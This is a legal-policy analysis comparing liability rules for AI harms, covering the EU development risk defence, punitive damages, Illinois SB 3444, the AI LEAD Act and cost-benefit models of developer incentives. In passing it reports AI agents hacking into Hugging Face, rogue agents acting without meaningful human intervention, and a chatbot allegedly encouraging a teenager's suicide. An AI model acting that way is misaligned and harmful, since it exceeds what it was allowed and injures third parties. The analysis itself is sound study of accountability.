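The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. However, European law has a defence close to arguing that nobody expected a capability.

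Under article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that, when it put the product on the market or while the product was within its control, "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*.

According to the directive's preamble, the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 law the same way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The developer in case 1 therefore can't rely on its own ignorance, because other companies had known for years that models could learn to hack and had published tests for it.

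The English judgment in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) goes further. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer could not use the defence for hacking skill merely because it couldn't tell how skilled the next model would be. The defence would cover only a danger that no expert had recognised in any model.

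Under the 1985 directive, countries could exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products. Others excluded it only for certain products, such as food and medicines in Spain, medicines in Hungary, medicines and genetically modified organisms in Germany, and products derived from the human body in France. The new directive lets countries keep these exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so the list could still change. Countries can add new exclusions only for specific categories of product, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest.

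Countries that exclude the defence have decided that manufacturers, rather than victims, should bear the cost of unforeseen harm. Countries that keep it fear that manufacturers would otherwise stop developing new products. Weil and Ramakrishnan have much the same disagreement.

A dangerous ability is not necessarily a defect. A kitchen knife isn't defective because someone can stab people with it, and neither is a hacking model that works as its buyers expect. The patients would have to argue that the public was entitled to expect safeguards against attacks on hospitals. The developer in case 3 would probably lose that argument, but the one in case 4 might win it if it had controlled access properly. Article 13 doesn't let the manufacturer of a defective product pay less because someone else's act also contributed to the damage, so the attacker's crime would not reduce what a liable developer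 owed.

### Where the state of mind comes back

Compensation depends on what the victims have lost, but American courts can also award *punitive damages* to punish the defendant and deter others. Under the American Law Institute's earlier summary of tort law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, these damages require conduct that is outrageous because of an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". So the developer's state of mind matters for punitive damages even when the patients can win compensation without proving it.

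Ford escaped a criminal conviction over the Pinto but had to pay punitive damages in a civil case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*. A 13-year-old boy was severely burned when a Pinto stalled on a motorway and another car hit it from behind. The jury heard that Ford had known the fuel tank was weak and could have fixed it cheaply. It awarded the boy about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The court held that consciously disregarding a probable danger to the public was enough for punitive damages, so the boy did not have to prove that Ford intended to hurt anyone.

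A more recent verdict involved Tesla's Autopilot software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assessed the compensation at about $129 million. Because the driver had been careless, it put only a third of the blame on Tesla, which made the company's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so most of what it ordered Tesla to pay was punishment.

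Lawyers suing AI companies therefore have good reason to make claims about the companies' state of mind that they don't need for compensation. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI after the teenager's suicide, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, the family also claims that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing, and that the company compressed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed its mental health tests. If the family's claims are true, they would help show carelessness and could also lead a jury to award far more money.

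Under the usual standard, a developer is most likely to face punitive damages in cases 3 and 5. The table assumes that the patients can prove the model made the attack possible.

| Case | Negligence | Weil's strict liability | EU product rules | American punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither expected nor tested for | Liable if a reasonable company would have tested | Liable if the model counts as frontier AI | Liable if the model was defective; the defence would probably fail | Unlikely |
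| 2. Forecast, confirmed, sensible precautions | Probably not liable | Liable | Depends on what safety the public could expect | Unlikely |
| 3. Forecast, confirmed, cheap precautions left out | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Quite likely |
| 4. Trained for defenders, obtained by an attacker | Liable if careless about access | Liable | Probably not liable if it controlled access well | Unlikely, unless reckless about access |
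| 5. Trained for attackers and sold to them | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Very likely |

Weil's extra damages would instead depend on how great a catastrophe the developer had risked. The developer in case 2 might have to pay them even though it took care, if the attack showed that its model could have done something far worse.

European regulators must also consider the developer's state of mind. Under article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The size of the fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Under article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, regulators must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the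 amount.

Negligence is a low bar here. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about similar wording in the EU's data protection law, the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if its managers did not know about the conduct. If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, a developer couldn't escape a fine by keeping its executives uninformed.

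Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or carelessly committing a breach, such as failing to evaluate a model, whether or not the developer intended the model's capabilities. If the companies in the five cases were large enough to have these duties, the developer in case 1 could be fined for skipping the tests, although its model's hacking skill was an accident. The developer in case 4 deliberately trained its model to hack, but it would have committed no breach if it had evaluated the model, reduced the risks and protected the model properly against theft.

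## Bills that would make liability depend on fault, and what each rule rewards

When an AI model causes a disaster, some American legislators want to make victims prove more than carelessness, and others want to let them prove less. The choice matters more because the federal government is relying on lawsuits to make AI safe. As Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But she found few precedents on how careful developers have to be. Experts also think American law may not cover rogue AI agents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

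### The Illinois shield

In February 2026 state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under section 10, the developer of a large model would not be liable for the worst harms, which the bill calls "critical harms", if it did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause them and met two other conditions. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and it must have published a transparency report with the model. The protocol describes how the company tests for foreseeable critical harms, what results would worry it and what it might do about them. The report summarises the test results.

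The shield covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train or used more than $100 million of computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that the model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also come from either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

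The attack on the hospital would probably fall outside the shield, because a human attacker directs it and it might injure fewer than 100 patients. The patients could still sue for negligence. But if the attacker had used the model to make a germ that killed 200 people, the victims' families would get nothing from the developer unless it had been at least reckless. Because the shield starts at 100 victims, a careless developer could owe compensation for an outbreak with 99 victims but not for one with 100.

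The test concerns the harm, so it makes no difference whether the developer trained the model for the dangerous skill. If we replace the hospital attack with the outbreak, the developer in case 2 keeps the shield, the developer in case 4 keeps it unless it was reckless about who got access, and the developer in case 5 loses it. In case 3 the families would have to persuade a court that leaving out a cheap safeguard was reckless, not just careless. The bill doesn't define recklessness or specify who has to prove it, and either point could decide a close case. American courts often award punitive damages for reckless indifference, so the families could win ordinary compensation only if they also had a good claim to punitive damages.

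The bill is most lenient about capabilities that nobody expected. A developer need not publish either document if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it has already evaluated. If the developer in case 1 had evaluated an earlier model and found it harmless, it could release the next one without new documents and keep the shield, even if the new model turned out to be good at designing pathogens. But a court could find it unreasonable to have expected no material difference, given how suddenly Mythos Preview turned out to be good at exploits.

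A developer can also satisfy the bill by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency examine its models. Under a literal reading, either step satisfies the entire subsection that creates the shield, including the condition about recklessness. A court would more likely apply the shortcut only to the bill's document requirements, since no developer can guarantee in advance that it will not be reckless.

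### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that a transparency law should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description is slightly too strong, because a reckless developer would still be liable.

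Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". She said that liability for highly dangerous activities usually does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that someone did something intentionally with AI. Her first point applies only if courts treat building AI models as a highly dangerous activity, which they have not yet done. Victims could also try to prove recklessness instead, which would be easier than proving intent. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

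Munis adds that the bill has no measure to enforce the published safety plans. A developer that broke its own plan would lose the shield, a severe penalty after a catastrophe but no penalty if nothing went wrong. The condition also covers only the period before release, so a company that published a plan to monitor its users and then neglected it would keep the shield unless the neglect was reckless.

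The bill never reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate set a committee deadline of 27 March and extended it three times. When the last extension ran out on 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that had first received it in February. In July the governor signed a different AI safety bill, SB 315.

Anthropic had supported a rival bill, SB 3261. As Munis describes it, the bill would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. A developer would be liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, and Munis mentions no requirement of intent or recklessness. In a catastrophe like the outbreak, the bill would mainly help the families by giving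 them information. They could use the published plan and the incident reports as evidence, but they would still have to prove ordinary negligence.

### Unexpected skills as part of the design

The federal AI LEAD Act is much closer to the law on faulty cars and toys. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Dick Durbin, a Democratic one, introduced it in September 2025. In Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a defective AI system. The bill would class AI systems as products, and victims could sue in federal court. Under section 101 of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim wins by proving that the developer's failure in any one of these respects caused the harm:

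- it did not take reasonable care over the system's design;
- it did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- it made an express promise about the system that turned out to be untrue;
- it supplied a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The design and warning rules are forms of negligence. Liability for a defective system is strict, so the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". Nobody has to prove intent or recklessness.

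This is also the only one of these bills known to deal expressly with incidental capabilities. It defines a system's design to include the usual result of the development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Design also includes the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning. So a developer couldn't argue that it never designed its model to hack. It might argue that an extremely rare skill is not the *usual* result of its process, but that argument would be weak for hacking.

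But the definition doesn't make the developer liable for every unexpected skill. A victim who claims the design was defective must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a *foreseeable* risk. That would be fairly easy if a model had helped someone make a pathogen and a cheap data filter would have prevented it. It would be harder for the hospital's patients, because data filters do little to prevent hacking. They could point to the model's weak refusals, since training is part of design, but the definition doesn't mention checks on customers. A claim about warnings also depends on whether the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific knowledge of the time.

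The strict rule has no exception for undiscoverable dangers, so it looks like the best route for victims of a capability that no expert had predicted. But the bill doesn't define "unreasonably dangerous", and a court could well apply the term by asking whether a safer model was possible. The claim would then differ little from negligence.

Businesses that use AI systems could also be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the victim can sue the business that deployed the system, which can then try to recover the money from the developer. This helps when a solvent company ran the model, but not when the only user was a criminal. Where the developer and the business are both at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. The phrase is odd, because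 joint and several liability ordinarily lets a victim collect the whole sum from either party. If a court gave more weight to the word "portion", the patients might be unable to collect the attacker's share from the developer.

The bill leaves companies to decide how to make their systems safe. Its sponsors' summary, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, presents this as an advantage because liability still gives developers a reason to be careful. The bill would override conflicting state laws, probably including a liability shield like the one in SB 3444, but would let states give victims stronger protection. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 has similar product-liability rules, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

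### Reckless design and hacking agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that he and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, have since introduced the bill, and describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents on both the operators and developers of agents.

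SB 3444 would require victims of a catastrophe to prove at least recklessness to get any money. In Hawley's plan, a recklessness standard would mostly extend liability, because the existing hacking statute requires intentional access. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for a new crime but a worse one for compensation. Whether the bill would leave victims better off depends on whether they could still sue for negligence under state law. On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack looks more negligent than reckless, so even the incident that prompted the bill might not meet its standard.

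"Reckless design" also leaves open whether a developer that ran no tests would be liable, and the answer determines whether the bill gives companies a reason to test.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing on the subject that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thought state tort law could adapt, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

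A week after that hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the act as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

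Third parties are people like the hospital's patients, who never bought or used the model. Under existing law, they may have more trouble proving that the company owed them a duty of care than proving that it was at fault. Congress could give them a clear right to sue and still choose any of the usual standards, from recklessness to strict liability. That right would help the patients far less if they had to prove what the company's executives were thinking.

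Leading senators were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The design requirement resembles Walzer's demand that soldiers intend *not* to harm civilians, though a court would need some way to tell whether a company had pursued the goal or only announced it. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

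### One model under five rules

To compare the incentives these standards create, suppose a developer has a model with a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. For $5 million it can run tests that would reveal the hazard, and for another $60 million it can add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.5%. It can't build the safeguards without the tests, because it wouldn't know what to guard against.

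Without care, the expected harm is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. With care, it is $100 million. Spending $65 million on care therefore prevents $300 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. Suppose the developer wants nobody to get hurt but decides only on cost, that courts make no mistakes, and that a liable developer pays for all the harm. The table shows the developer's expected costs, including any damages.

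| Rule | No tests or safeguards | Tests only | Tests and safeguards | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for intent only | $0 | $5 million | $65 million | Do nothing |
| Recklessness, if an untested hazard is not "known" | $0 | $405 million | $65 million | Do nothing |
| Recklessness, if failing to test counts | $400 million | $405 million | $65 million | Take care |
| Negligence | $400 million | $405 million | $65 million | Take care |
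| Strict liability | $400 million | $405 million | $165 million | Take care |

If the developer is liable only for intended harm, it has no financial reason to prevent unintended harm, and other people bear an expected loss of $400 million.

The two versions of recklessness create opposite incentives to test. If a developer can be reckless only about hazards it has confirmed, the $5 million test is a bad investment, because it turns a company with no liability into one that must spend another $60 million or risk paying $20 billion. If the court treats failing to test as reckless, ignorance no longer protects the developer, so it takes the same care as it would under negligence.

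SB 3444 falls between these two versions because the developer must publish a protocol to get the shield. If the developer promises the $5 million tests and runs them, it will find the hazard, and adding the safeguards will then be its cheapest option. But the bill requires the protocol only to describe the developer's tests, and sets no standard for them. A developer could promise a $1 million test that misses the hazard, follow its protocol, publish the reassuring results and keep the shield, at a total cost of $1 million. A court might call this wilful blindness if the developer had chosen the weak test deliberately, but victims would need evidence of that. The bill would work much better if an outside body had to approve the tests.

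Negligence and the stricter version of recklessness reward different choices when a precaution is only just worth its cost. Suppose the developer could spend a further $80 million to cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.05%. This would prevent $90 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. Under a negligence rule the developer would take the precaution, because doing so would lower its expected total cost from $165 million to $145 million. But a jury would be unlikely to call it reckless to refuse to spend $80 million to prevent $90 million of expected harm, so under a recklessness rule the developer would stop at $65 million.

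Strict liability makes the careful developer pay $100 million more on average than negligence does. That money compensates people who are harmed despite the developer's safeguards. The developer chooses the same safeguards under both rules, but the extra cost may affect whether it releases the model.

### A developer that cannot pay

These results change if the harm would cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose the developer can pay at most $4 billion. If it takes no care, its expected liability is 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million, under either negligence or strict liability.

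Under negligence, the developer still takes care, because spending $65 million on it removes the liability. Under strict liability, it would spend the same $65 million and still face a 0.5% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. Taking care would then have an expected cost of $85 million, $5 million more than doing nothing.

In this example, negligence works better than strict liability, but only for a fairly narrow range of companies. The reason is the one Ramakrishnan gives, that a careful developer escapes liability. Negligence makes a developer take care if it can pay more than $3.25 billion, while strict liability does so only if it can pay more than about $4.33 billion. A company that can pay less than $3.25 billion would not take care under either rule.

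The result also depends on how courts handle causation. The safeguards cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, so they would prevent only three out of four disasters. If a court could tell which ones, the careless developer would pay only for those. Its expected liability would fall to 1.5% of $4 billion, or $60 million, which is less than the $65 million cost of care. In practice, courts can rarely tell. Victims normally have to show only that the safeguards would probably have saved them, and a three-in-four chance is enough. If the safeguards prevented fewer than half of all disasters, victims might lose every case.

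Larger companies have the same problem with larger harms. Suppose a company with $100 billion could cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. This would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, but the company would have a reason to spend at most $1.5 billion on the reduction under strict liability, and at most $2 billion under negligence.

Legislators could require developers to buy insurance. If the developer in the example had to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost, the premium would be $400 million without care and $100 million with it. The developer would again take care under strict liability, because safeguards and premium together would cost $165 million instead of $400 million. This works only if insurers can judge how dangerous a particular model is. If they charged every developer the same premium, they would remove the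 reason to take care.

### The case for requiring more than carelessness

Supporters of a higher threshold worry first that a single lawsuit could bankrupt a company over a very unlikely disaster, which no company can rule out when it releases a useful model to hundreds of millions of people. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum warns Congress against open-ended liability that could produce too many lawsuits.

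But by protecting the developer, SB 3444 would leave the loss with the victims, who are much less able to bear it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models. One of its findings is that such harms can be too large for any victim or business customer to absorb or insure. The developer decides whether to release the model and can raise its prices to cover the risk, while someone killed in an outbreak may never have heard of the company.

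A cap on damages would deal with ruin more directly than a fault threshold, and victims would still receive some compensation. But in the example, a $4 billion cap would affect a rich developer as if it had only $4 billion. Under strict liability, doing nothing would then be the developer's cheapest option. To avoid this, the cap would have to be above $4.33 billion or apply only to developers that had taken reasonable care.

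Supporters also argue that liability would deprive the public of useful models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would earn its developer $120 million before safety costs and be worth another $500 million to its users. After $65 million in safety costs and $100 million in expected harm, releasing it would have a net benefit of $455 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $45 million on average and wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, the developer would make $55 million and would release it.

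This is a good argument for negligence over strict liability, but it does not support SB 3444, because a careful developer already pays nothing under negligence. The case for a recklessness threshold also has to rely on the fact that courts make mistakes. Jurors who have just heard about 200 deaths may think that any missing precaution was careless. If the developer expected them to find it negligent 60% of the time despite taking proper care, its expected cost would rise to $125 million, and it would again keep the model off the market. A higher threshold would reduce such mistakes, but it would also excuse developers that really were careless.

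A legislature could tell courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had followed a published safety plan approved by independent auditors, and let victims try to prove otherwise. The AI LEAD Act takes a weaker approach. It would let a court consider whether a developer complied with safety regulations, but the court could still find the product defective. Illinois will have some of what such a presumption requires once the audits under SB 315 begin.

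Others see immunity as an incentive for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot that governments could offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company with immunity could be fully open about its practices because its records could no longer be used to sue it. This is an advantage when companies would otherwise have a reason not to test.

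The value of immunity depends on the liability rule it replaces, though. Under negligence, a careful developer in the example expects to pay $65 million with or without immunity, so immunity is worth most to careless developers. A careful developer would value it only if it didn't trust juries. Under strict liability, immunity would save the careful developer $100 million. A state that first adopted strict liability could therefore demand far more in exchange for immunity than Illinois would have got through SB 3444.

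The remaining argument is that users control what a model does. According to The Fulcrum, the federal framework would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

Making a developer pay for everything its customers choose to do would be unfair, but a court can take account of the customer's part without excusing the developer completely. Under another proposal from the Future of Life Institute, developers, distributors and businesses that deploy a model could all be liable, each in proportion to its contribution to the harm. A developer could not shift its share to business customers by contract, or defend itself by arguing that the model "acted on its own". In the hospital case, the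 user in control is a criminal who may be abroad, unknown or penniless. If the developer could simply blame him, the patients might get nothing for an injury that a cheap safeguard would have prevented.

The argument about control also applies poorly to SB 3444, because half of the bill's definition of critical harm concerns a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention". In those cases, no user is in control, and the developer is best placed to prevent the harm.
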